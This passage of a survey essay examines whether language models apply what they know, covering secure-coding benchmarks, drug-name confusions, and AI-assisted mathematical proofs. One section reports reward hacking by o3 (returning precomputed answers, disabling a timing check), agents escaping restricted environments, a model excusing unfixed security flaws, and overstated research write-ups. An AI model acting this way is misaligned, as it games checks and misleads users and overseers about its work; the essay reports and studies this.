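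In one task, Kimi-K3 had to write an importer for uploaded archives. The files were in YAML, a format that can hold commands to create program objects as well as plain data. Kimi-K3 used the default YAML reader, which runs those commands even when they come from an attacker. It also wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed a problem with corrupt archives. The importer passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe reader for the same task.

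Success also depended on the type of flaw. Across the six models, 34.3% of attempts produced working, secure code when the danger was a memory error, compared with 0.7% when it was revealing information to the wrong people. Wu and colleagues point out that a careful programmer checks memory limits anyway, while the code doesn't show which data is confidential. In some of the leaks, the model may therefore have known that programs shouldn't reveal secrets but had no way to tell what the company regarded as secret.

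These rates don't show that models are worse than human programmers, who made each of these mistakes first. The researchers also favoured vulnerabilities that were hard to fix. Some models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often reproduced the project's published code from memory, including its flaw. This would happen less in a private project.

Models do much better on familiar precautions. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, asked two coding agents, running Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to build a web app with logins, file uploads and administrator pages. They left the security choices to the agents, then ran 33 attacks on the apps. According to Amplifying's *AI Security Decisions*, the agents' apps withstood 96% and 92% of the attacks when built with FastAPI, a common Python tool for building web services. In all three runs, both agents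 stored passwords in scrambled form and kept ordinary users out of the administrator pages. Neither agent limited how often someone could send requests, a precaution that slows down attackers guessing passwords.

### What a reminder adds

If a model knows a rule and only fails to recall it, a reminder should help. Wu and colleagues repeated their test with four models, adding one sentence to ask for code that was secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities. Three of the models improved by 15 to 22 percentage points, and their code worked about as often as before.

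Patir and colleagues made the same comparison with GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, a small coding model from OpenAI. They used CWEval, a set of short programming tasks, and BaxBench, a 2025 benchmark of 392 tasks that each require writing the server side of a web application.

Naming the type of weakness is a stronger cue. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, tried this with Claude Sonnet 4 on SusVibes, a set of 186 requests for new features in open-source projects. Their ordinary prompt already included a general reminder about security, so they have no figure for a prompt without one.

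The table gives the share of tasks in which the code both worked and withstood the attacks.

| Test and model | Security not mentioned | General reminder | Weakness named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last Secure Code Benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | not tested |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark, GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | not tested |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark, Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | not tested |
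| Last Secure Code Benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | not tested |
| CWEval, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 60.5% | 72.3% | not tested |
| BaxBench, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 34.2% | 38.3% | not tested |
| SusVibes, Claude Sonnet 4 | not tested | 11.8% | 15.1% |

The reminder nearly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate, so a good part of its earlier failures came from not considering security at all. But more than half of its attempts still failed. A general reminder doesn't tell a model which of hundreds of possible weaknesses to look for, so the remaining failures could come from not noticing the specific weakness or from not knowing how to prevent it.

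The SusVibes result points to the second explanation, at least for Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. Telling it the type of weakness helped with only about six more of the 186 tasks. When it had to choose the likely weaknesses from a list before writing the code, it did about as well (14.5%), but the share of working programs fell from 57% to 50%.

A model can apply a general rule but miss the specific check that a task needs. In one of Patir and colleagues' tasks, the program had to put text from a user in a header of a web response. An attacker can insert extra headers by adding a line break to that text. A version of Qwen2.5 with extra security training followed the rule about validating input, but it only checked that the text was valid Unicode. Line breaks are valid Unicode, so the attack succeeded.

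Other tests of reminders gave different results. In *Broken by Default* (2026), telling five older models to follow good security practice lowered their average share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%. Flaws in how the programs reserve memory hardly changed. One of several other studies reviewed in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) found that reminders changed the types of flaws but did not significantly reduce their number. In the original BaxBench study, a reminder helped reasoning models but not the others, which fits the idea that reminders mainly help models that can work out how to apply them.

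### Flaws that models copy and later recognize

Existing code in a project can also mislead agents that read it. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave five models 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects, each in two versions. The task was the same in both, but similar code elsewhere in the project included a safety check in one version and lacked it in the other. A typical check makes sure that data fits into the memory reserved for it.

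When the similar code was unsafe, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average than when it was safe. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. The model could write the secure version, since it nearly always did so when it had a safe example to follow.

Without mentioning security, the researchers then asked three models to review their own vulnerable solutions and report any bugs. GPT-6 Astra identified the exact flaw in 75.8% of cases, GLM-5.3 in 69.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 64.2%. The researchers didn't ask for reviews of the secure solutions, so we don't know how often the models would have reported flaws that weren't there. Still, a hint about as bare as the one Gick and Holyoak gave their students was enough for the models to find the flaw in most cases.

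When they weren't asked the question, the models almost never mentioned the flaw. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in its closing message for 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions, and GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 never did.

In a separate conversation, Sun and colleagues asked why the models had written the code that way. About three-quarters of the answers cited similar, equally vulnerable code elsewhere in the project. Explanations given after the fact can be made up, but comparing the two versions shows that the similar code did influence what the models wrote.

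Following a project's existing style is normally good practice, so the models were applying a sensible rule where another should have overridden it. A warning not to copy bugs from existing code reduced the effect, as did a general security reminder, but unsafe examples still lowered every model's results by at least 11 points. In a separate experiment with web applications, models benefited less from safe examples when given the warning than when told to follow the existing style. The warning seems to have made them rely less on existing code, whether safe or unsafe.

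### False assumptions in medical requests

In medicine, a model may fail to apply a fact as simple as two names referring to the same drug. For example, a patient who doesn't know that Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen might ask a model why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. Researchers can test whether the model has the relevant knowledge by asking it if the two names refer to the same drug. This leaves less doubt than the clinical probe study described earlier, in which it was unclear whether a model had recognized the danger in a patient's message.

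Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, tested five models that matched brand and generic drug names almost perfectly. They then gave the models 50 requests, each of which treated a drug's brand and generic names as two different drugs. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with all 50, and Llama 3 8B complied with 47. Llama 3 70B did best, but it rejected only 21.

The researchers next told the models they could reject a request. GPT-4o rejected 31 of the 50 and GPT-4 rejected 32, while the Llama models hardly changed. When the researchers also told the models to recall information about the drugs, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each rejected 47 requests and correctly explained that both names referred to the same drug. With both instructions, Llama 3 8B often refused too, but mostly without giving the right reason.

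Telling a model that it may refuse gives it no information about drugs. The improvement in GPT-4 and GPT-4o therefore suggests that they had tended to comply rather than object, perhaps because their training had rewarded them for doing what users ask. But permission to refuse also hints that something could be wrong with the request, which might lead the model to check it. To separate the two effects, researchers could have a model list any problems with a request before responding. A model that lists the confusion over names and still complies has identified the problem but not acted on it.

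Chen and colleagues also retrained two of the models on 300 examples that paired such requests with clear refusals. On cancer drugs that weren't among the examples, GPT-4o mini's refusal rate rose from 12% to 100%, and it gave the right reason in 79% of cases. The training carried over to other confusions, such as treating a writer and their pseudonym as two people.

All five models came out in 2024 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, a newer article on patients' mistaken assumptions, discusses people who ask whether they could have caught HIV from a door handle. A therapist would try to show such a patient that the fear is unfounded. A model may instead list unlikely ways it could happen and offer reassurance, which can prolong the fear. The article presents this as a clinical concern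 and doesn't measure how often it happens.

### Describing a strategy and carrying it out

Business problems show that a model may also think of the right rule and then fail to apply it correctly. In one wording of the market games in *Scaffolding the Strategist*, the sellers are two cafés at a seaside resort. Three of the eight questions required a model to work out something hidden, such as a rival's costs from its prices. GPT-5.2 judged separately whether each answer identified the right principle and whether it applied the principle correctly.

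Each model answered these three questions 27 times in each of five conditions:

| Condition | GPT-4.1-mini described / carried out | GPT-5-mini described / carried out |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 29.6% / 0% | 37.0% / 18.5% |
| Commit to a method first | 29.6% / 0% | 33.3% / 11.1% |
| Look for contradictions | 18.5% / 0% | 14.8% / 11.1% |
| State principles, predict, then decide | 33.3% / 3.7% | 25.9% / 25.9% |
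| Argue against the first conclusion | 25.9% / 0% | 22.2% / 7.4% |

Without help, GPT-5-mini described the right strategy ten times and carried it out five times. The paper reports a gap of 29.6%, or eight cases. If that gap again counts cases where the model described the strategy but didn't carry it out, the model did both only twice, and its other three successes came without a correct description. So its descriptions were a poor guide to whether it would succeed.

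Failing to notice that a principle applies is probably a small part of the problem here, because the questions call directly for an economic analysis. The models had to turn a principle into several steps of calculation, and GPT-4.1-mini almost never managed this, whatever the prompt. In another question, GPT-5-mini had to work out from prices and market shares whether the hassle of walking grew in proportion to the distance or to its square. According to the paper, it analysed the figures correctly but then chose the wrong option.

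The models only answered written questions about a market, so the result is better evidence of whether they can finish an analysis than of how they would run a business over months.

### Acting against the user's wishes

Perkins, Jay and Tishman distinguished inclination from ability and sensitivity. The clearest cases of missing inclination come from tests of AI agents. In June 2025, METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, described models that cheated on its tests by reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring to get a high score instead of doing the task.

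METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a program that did a calculation quickly. Its program looked up the correct answer, which the scoring system had already computed, and returned that. It also disabled a step that the scoring system needed to measure the time properly, so the program seemed to run almost instantly. METR asked o3 ten times whether such a plan was what the user intended, and o3 said no every time. In some other tasks, o3 consistently said its tricks were acceptable.

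The question is itself a cue, so the ten answers don't prove that o3 had considered the user's wishes while it was working. But in its program's comments, o3 called the trick a shortcut and explained that the real calculation would run only outside the test. On another task, METR added instructions to solve the problem in the intended way or not to cheat. These had very little effect, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. If it had only failed to notice that cheating was unwelcome, the instructions should have fixed the problem.

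METR found such cheating in only 0.7% of o3's runs on a broad set of software and research tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research problems where o3 could see the scoring code, and on one of those problems it happened in every run. METR knew of only one person who had cheated in this way, even though people earned more for higher scores. However, people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

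METR also considers a more innocent explanation, that a model may treat a test as a game in which finding loopholes is part of the challenge. To check, METR told o3 that its work would help scientists with research that had real consequences, and o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs. But the story was somewhat contrived, and o3 may not have treated it as true.

The problem continued after o3. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted and by how deceptive it was. Its serious examples include agents that broke out of the restricted environments they were supposed to work in. Wu and colleagues found a milder form when security experts read records of failed programming tasks. Kimi-K3's own tests sometimes revealed a security problem, but the model justified not fixing it, in one case by claiming that "the test is too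 strict".

A model's inclination can also vary with small changes in a request. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* tested OpenAI and Anthropic models in four scenarios and found that their behaviour depended strongly on the wording of the prompt. A rate measured with one prompt may therefore poorly predict what a model will do with another.

### When a model should say nothing

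A model that mentioned every relevant rule would be tiresome. Someone who wants a ten-line script to rename holiday photos doesn't need a warning about attackers, and people who get many pointless warnings tend to stop reading them. Some of the omissions in these studies may be what most users want.

This defence is stronger for omitting a comment than for omitting a precaution, because a programmer can add a memory check without mentioning it and the user loses nothing. It is also weak where the model itself introduced the flaw, as in the C and C++ projects, because the user has no other reason to suspect it. It works better for limits on how often people can send requests, which a prototype may not need.

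Even a silent precaution can do harm, and counts as over-application, if it changes what the user asked for. Patir and colleagues had models critique and improve their own code. In one task, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini replaced the required encryption method with a more secure one, so the result no longer worked with the program that had to decrypt it. In another, Qwen2.5 avoided a dangerous system command by listing files in a different way, but the task required the output of that command.

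A test can account for this by giving credit only for code that is secure and does what the user requested. On CWEval, self-criticism raised the share of GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's working programs that were secure from 71.3% to 95.8%. But fewer programs worked, so the share of all programs that were both working and secure fell from 60.5% to 57.1%.

A test of comments and refusals can use selectivity, the measure from the car wash questions. In this case, selectivity is how often a model objects when it should, minus how often it objects when it shouldn't.

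In Chen and colleagues' study, the retrained GPT-4o mini rejected all 100 illogical requests about cancer drugs but also failed to comply with 5 of 20 sensible ones, which gives a rough selectivity of 1.00 − 0.25 = 0.75. For Llama 3 8B, it is 0.99 − 0.40 = 0.59. The researchers consider this balance acceptable because the models explained their refusals. But 20 requests is a small sample, and users might be less accepting if a model turned down a quarter of their reasonable questions.

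Selectivity treats a missed danger and a needless warning as equally bad, which they seldom are. A remark about a rule is worth making if *pL* > *c*, where *p* is the probability that the rule matters in the given case, *L* is the loss the remark would prevent if it does, and *c* is the burden on the user of reading it. A model that builds an archive importer for a public website should mention a flaw it can't fix even if an attack is unlikely, because *L* is large. If the user will only import files they made themselves, *p* is close to zero and the same remark is a nuisance. A good test would include both requests, and a model would pass by giving the warning only in the first.

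## Whether models bring the right idea to unsolved problems

A programmer who forgets a security rule can look it up. Research is harder because nobody knows in advance which of the things they have learned will help. Until 2025, many people argued that models were especially bad at recognizing what would help. They reasoned that models' knowledge had to be inert, since models had read almost everything but discovered almost nothing. By the end of 2026, models had proved several of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, but people had posed those problems, and computers could check the answers.

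### The argument from missing discoveries

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked a scientist he was interviewing why models hadn't made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery" if they had memorized practically all of human knowledge. He said a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a cure. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) quotes him and adds that he said nobody had given a good answer.

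The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Models hold more knowledge than any person.
2. A person who held that much knowledge would connect parts of it and make discoveries.
3. Models have made few discoveries or none.
4. So models don't connect what they know in the way a person would.

Thomas Wolf, a cofounder of the AI company Hugging Face, made a similar complaint in 2025. According to Slashdot, a technology news site, he wrote that models only fill in the blanks between existing facts, and that real breakthroughs would require them to generate unexpected questions. A few lucky finds wouldn't have answered such critics, who wanted models to produce insights about as reliably as scientists do.

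Premise 2 was always doubtful. Nobody has ever known as much as a model, so we can only guess what someone who did would discover. The students who had just memorized the general's story rarely connected it with the doctor's problem, even though they had only a few stories to consider. Someone who knows 100,000 ideas has about five billion pairs to consider, and almost all are worthless.

The argument also doesn't distinguish between failing to answer a question and never raising it. The blog Marginal Revolution recounts a 2023 quip that models had probably made new connections and "we just haven't asked them", but it expressed less confidence in this by 2025. Gwern, an essayist who writes about AI, observed that models came close to real insight only when someone gave them the right hints. On that view, their knowledge was inert, like the students'.

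Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI safety researcher, set a stricter standard. He thinks someone who really has a concept can find new instances of it and new analogies to it, adapt it to new constraints, and work out what new evidence means for it. He suggested removing every mention of angular momentum from a model's training text while leaving in ordinary momentum and rotation. He would be impressed if the model could then learn the idea from a few examples and answer questions about it. He would be much less impressed if a model learned to pick out things that are red and smaller than a microwave, because that concept only combines two the model already has.

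Few people have the means to train a model for such a test. In 2025, some in the debate proposed mathematics as a more practical test, because anyone with the right training can check an original proof without running an experiment. That September, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The QMA Singularity* that a model could help a researcher get unstuck but almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper.

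### Three proofs from November 2026

The first proof settled a conjecture that Aaronson had posed with Andris Ambainis. It concerns polynomials whose variables are all 0 or 1 and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. To find a variable's influence, flip it, square the change in the polynomial's value, and average over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example:

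*f*(*x*) = 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃

Flipping *x*₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of *x*₃ is 0.01. *x*₁ and *x*₂ each have an influence of 0.02, because each affects the value only when the other is 1. The conjecture is that however many variables there are, at least one has an influence no smaller than a fixed power of *v*/*d*, where *v* is the variance of the polynomial's value and *d* is its degree.

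This puts a limit on quantum computers. The probability that a quantum computer answers yes to a question about a string of bits is a polynomial of this kind, with a degree at most twice the number of times the computer reads the string. An ordinary computer can estimate that probability by repeatedly reading the most influential remaining bit. So for yes-or-no questions about most random strings, a quantum computer can't manage with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026) explains that the theorem applies to how often a computer has to read its data. It leaves total computing time open.

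People chose this problem, and many had worked on it since Aaronson and Ambainis published it in 2009. The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) ran its own research system on an unreleased Anthropic model and had a complete proof on the third day. PSI says the proof builds on ideas of Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August wrote to PSI that the proof draws on several lines of work in two fields and brings everything together "in a rather magical way". Aaronson (2026) writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he doesn't know how much of the credit belongs to the model and how much to PSI's software for organizing its work.

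The second proof is about minimum spanning trees. The task is to find the cheapest set of roads that connects a set of towns, given the cost of each possible road between them. For decades, computer scientists had looked for a method that makes no random choices and takes a number of steps proportional to the size of the network. Their best method without random choices was slower by a factor that grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network anyone could build. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (2026) removed that factor in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*.

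The researchers give most of the credit for the proof to GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own work was to verify the proof, then simplify and clarify it. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on the same problem.

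A human expert contributed much more to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 says that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that it gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can be from its expected value. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's account that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

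*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of work with OpenAI's release of more than 370 results in October, most of which came from a single prompt. In the same report, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Patel had asked for connections across a body of knowledge that large. But Alpöge could suggest which parts to try, and his accounts don't show exactly which ideas were his.

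All three problems are at or near level 3, because someone stated what to prove but not how. The spanning tree result is the clearest case, because its authors say they contributed almost none of the ideas. Alpöge's guidance makes the early work on the Riemann hypothesis more like cued application. The proofs show that premise 3 is false, at least for mathematics. But they don't match Patel's example of the cure, where nobody asks about the two symptoms, so noticing the connection would be level 4.

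### Old ideas in new places

Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof in November that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture related to the P ≠ NP problem. The conjecture concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers, which is the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus. For a table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Computers can find large determinants quickly. The conjecture is, roughly, that no comparably short series of additions and multiplications gives the permanent.

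According to Aaronson, both proofs seem to finish with diagonalization, "the oldest trick in the book". Georg Cantor used it in the nineteenth century to show that no list can contain every infinite sequence of digits. He described a sequence that differs from the first one on the list in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on, so it can't be on the list.

Any current model can explain Cantor's diagonal argument, but it doesn't appear in the conjecture. Researchers in Geometric Complexity Theory, a well-known programme, had taken a different approach to a closely related question, and neither proof uses that approach. If nobody at the two companies suggested diagonalization, the models applied a textbook idea to a problem where many experts were looking for something else. Most of the difficulty was probably in the step before the diagonalization, a kind of compression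 that Aaronson calls highly nontrivial.

Models have also connected separate fields. Aaronson (2026) reported that in August 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems, including one about games in which the players share quantum particles. The problem was to prove that when they play many copies of a game at once, their chance of winning every copy falls exponentially with the number of copies. Henry Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he proved a weaker version in 2016 and always meant to return to the problem. The model's proof starts where his paper stopped and goes further using techniques that he thinks operator theorists and functional analysts probably know "in some collective fashion".

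A month earlier, Yuen had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem and made little progress. Its training data presumably covered the same techniques. We don't know whether the later model was better at recognizing that they applied or was given more time.

Wolf's complaint about filling in blanks partly fits these examples, since much of the material was already in the literature. It fits less well when a model reaches an answer that experts didn't expect. The number of steps needed to multiply two *n* × *n* tables of numbers grows roughly as *n*^ω, and mathematicians had wanted to know ω since the late 1960s. Many of Aaronson's colleagues were extremely confident that it was 2. Aaronson writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he had never expected a proof that it exceeds 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. OpenAI proved that it is 9/4. A model that only repeated the prevailing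 view would have looked for a proof that ω is 2.

Benson-Tilsen's standard is harder to meet, because he wanted new concepts as well as new uses of old ones. He said he could write a short program to produce endless definitions, some of which would be useful. But he would find it remarkable if a model had been the first to think of one of the standard notions of curvature. One candidate for a new concept of that kind is in OpenAI's October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes Moshkovitz, who had long worked towards a proof, as saying that this one uses "a completely new bizarre code". She also thinks a more natural code might have been enough, so it's too early to tell whether mathematicians will adopt the new one as they adopted curvature.

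In some of these cases, the model used an idea far better than it explained it. Moshkovitz thought the paper was too badly written for anyone to read without AI help. The paper named earlier results without discussing why they could be used despite theorems that seemed to rule out their use. But when she asked Astra for the properties of one part of the construction, it gathered them from claims scattered throughout the paper. The model could give an explanation on request that it had left out when writing for experts.

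Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Written versions would have run to more than 250,000 pages. A version of 76,000 lines appeared five days later, and Michael Rubinstein confirmed it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematicians learn from a successful check that the conclusion follows, but not why. By contrast, the researchers who had worked on the special case understood the Aaronson-Ambainis proof within weeks and wrote an exposition for other experts.

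### Hundreds of attempts

A model that finds the right idea after hundreds of wrong ones might seem to be guessing. In August, before Alpöge's proof, an Anthropic employee named Jarred asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 copies of itself vet the approaches. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it proved that a larger share of the zeros lie on the critical line than anyone had shown before.

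Anthropic says that Jarred's messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going", and seem to have helped Claude get over its early doubts about making progress. The encouragement contained no mathematics, so if it made a difference, it affected Claude's willingness to try rather than its knowledge. But Anthropic didn't report a comparison run without the encouragement.

Suppose that each attempt has a probability *p* of containing the right idea and that the attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of *n* attempts contains it is

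1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a probability *p* of 0.5% of succeeding, a single attempt almost always fails, but at least one of 650 independent attempts succeeds about 96% of the time. So a system that rarely thinks of the right idea can still prove a theorem if it has enough attempts and can recognize the one that worked. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model can learn from its failures, and this may make a long search more effective than this calculation implies.

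People search too, and a student who found the general's plan by trying each story in turn would still have applied it. Claude's 650 ideas are also far fewer than the billions of pairs a well-read person could form, so it must have been choosing ideas far better than chance. It seems reasonable to say that a system applies a concept when it finds the concept through its own search and selects it with its own checks. If people have to pick the one good idea from 650, they are doing much of the noticing.

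Success after a long search is still poor evidence of what a model will do on its first attempt. Someone who asks a model to polish a budget memo or write an archive importer gets only one attempt. A model could therefore prove a famous theorem after a long search but overlook a sunk cost in a single reply. Like the people in a typical sunk cost experiment, it would get no sign that its first answer was wrong.

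### When checking is slow or needs an expert

Mathematics suits this kind of search because a model can find out with little effort whether an idea works. Lean makes the final check very reliable. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the Lean community as having "full confidence" in Alpöge's proof a day after its release. Experts can take months to check a proof written in ordinary language.

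But Lean isn't essential to finding a proof. In the August run, Anthropic says, Claude had copies of itself review the argument, look for counterexamples and prove the result again from scratch. It also downloaded 54 papers to see whether anyone had found the result before. Claude and an employee wrote the Lean version afterwards. Some of OpenAI's October results had no Lean certificate when the company released them. The more important factor may be that a mathematical argument contains everything a competent reader needs to judge it.

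AI researchers can check a new training method automatically by training a model with it and measuring how well the model does, but each check costs money. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and the models' write-ups overstated their findings.

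This was also a level 3 problem, so the models' success in mathematics doesn't carry over to every clearly stated problem. One explanation is the number of attempts. With *p* at 0.5%, a budget of only 20 experiments gives less than a 10% chance of success. Another is that the November proofs came from other models, which were newer or unreleased. Epoch AI also tried two newer models whose knowledge already included the human method. They did better but still didn't fully solve the task, so thinking of the idea can't have been their only difficulty.

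In open-ended research, a model must also decide what its experiments show. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that human researchers had already investigated in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a failure rate. A computer can verify that an experiment ran, but it usually takes an expert to judge whether the results answer the question.

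In November 2026, a widely shared post announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics*, by the computer scientist Greg Durrett (2026), reports that many of the errors were the model's own and that experts spotted them quickly. One supposed error was a paper's claim that galaxy simulations agree with observations. Durrett's colleague Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist, thought the claim was perhaps generous but had evidence behind it. The model's correction relied too heavily on one way of calibrating the measurements. Astronomers generally avoid doing this because any single calibration is uncertain.

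This looks like over-application. Inconsistent calibration is a real problem in astronomy, and a model that searches for errors will find many papers to which it could apply. Torrey examined only a few claims in papers he knew, so his comments don't give an error rate for the full list. But no program can settle such cases, and each false alarm takes up an expert's time.

A paper on quantum gravity that appeared the same month and thanked GPT-6 Astra had a similar weakness. In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim (2026) writes that the paper doesn't come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity. It uses an approach that stalled in the 1980s, and he says it avoids a few of the old difficulties but assumes away or doesn't mention the rest. One difficulty is that the order in which physicists write certain quantities makes no difference in classical physics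 but leads to different quantum theories. A model could probably list these difficulties if asked. But a human physicist wrote the paper, so we can't tell whether Astra failed to raise them or the writer decided to go ahead anyway.

### Choosing what to work on

Level 4 in research means noticing a question worth answering that nobody has posed. Claude did something close to this in August. According to TechSpot, Claude began with the full Riemann hypothesis, didn't solve it, and turned to the question of how many zeros must lie on the critical line. Jarred hadn't asked for that. Without being asked, Claude also offered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

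But mathematicians had long been improving that lower bound, so Claude switched to a known problem and didn't have to think of a new one. The mathematician James Maynard also told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from any of Claude's approaches to a full proof of the hypothesis. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the line would allow for exceptions, because a few zeros off the line don't change a percentage of infinitely many.

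Within a project, researchers must also choose which experiment to run next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models do this on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Models designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent always ran them, so programming skill mattered less. Claude Opus 5.5's experiments used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as those in the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency on this test had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

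That is strong evidence that a model can choose informative experiments once someone has set the task. It is consistent with Epoch AI's result, because a researcher can be very good at choosing between ideas and still not think of the one that matters. The two tests also used different models. Neither test required a model to decide which research question deserved the computing power.

Moshkovitz imagines a future in which mathematics is "heavenly" for people with vision and creative ideas, because AI can check those ideas and carry them out. People would still do the work of level 4. Gwern thinks models lack the human tendency to let the mind wander when idle. He proposes a program that keeps drawing pairs of concepts from a model's memory, looks for a connection between them, and passes anything promising to a second model that acts as a critic. The program would be expensive to run because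 most pairs would produce nothing useful. The critic could also recognize a new theorem much more easily than a new cure, which somebody would have to test on patients.

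## How a good explanation leads people to misjudge a machine

Few people who use a language model can attack its programs or check its proofs, so most judge it by what it writes to them. Someone who has just read its clear account of sunk costs may expect it to spot the flaw in the budget memo too. Written out, the reasoning is:

1. This system explains the concept well.
2. People who explain the concept well can usually use it.
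3. So this system can use it.

Because the second premise is about people and the conclusion is about a machine, the argument also assumes that explaining and using a concept go together in machines as they do in people. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, argues that they don't in language models. He tested models on two engineering tasks, making compiled programs more efficient and tuning the settings of a learning algorithm. Where the models could observe little of what caused their results, they often succeeded but gave the wrong reason, with a gap of 31 percentage points in favour of action. They often diagnosed the problem correctly but failed to fix it where they could observe more, and the gap there was 30 points in favour of explanation. With only two tasks, something other than observability could account for the difference.

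### How much a good explanation should count

Let *C* mean that a system can use a concept competently, and *E* that it explains the concept well. By Bayes' rule, the probability of competence after a good explanation is

P(*C* | *E*) = P(*E* | *C*)P(*C*) / [P(*E* | *C*)P(*C*) + P(*E* | not *C*)P(not *C*)]

Suppose, for illustration, that competence and incompetence with a concept are equally likely beforehand, and that 97% of those who can use the concept explain it well. If 20% of those who can't use it also explain it well, a good explanation raises the probability of competence from 50% to 0.97 / (0.97 + 0.20), or 83%. If 90% of them do, the probability rises only to 0.97 / (0.97 + 0.90), or 52%.

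People and models that can apply a concept explain it equally well. Any difference in how strongly a good explanation indicates competence comes entirely from how often those who can't apply the concept can still explain it. Among people this share is probably modest, because students usually practise a concept while they learn to explain it, but a model may have read thousands of explanations of the same idea. The models in the 32-concept test defined 94% of the concepts correctly and still got many of the tasks wrong, so the researchers could infer little from a correct definition about which concepts a model would misuse.

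A poor explanation can be informative even when a good one isn't. In the second case, a poor explanation would lower the probability of competence from 50% to 23%. The calculation also gives no reason to distrust a model that has proved itself in other ways, since someone already 90% sure of its competence would be 91% sure after a good explanation.

### What people infer from a single answer

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how people generalize from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks.

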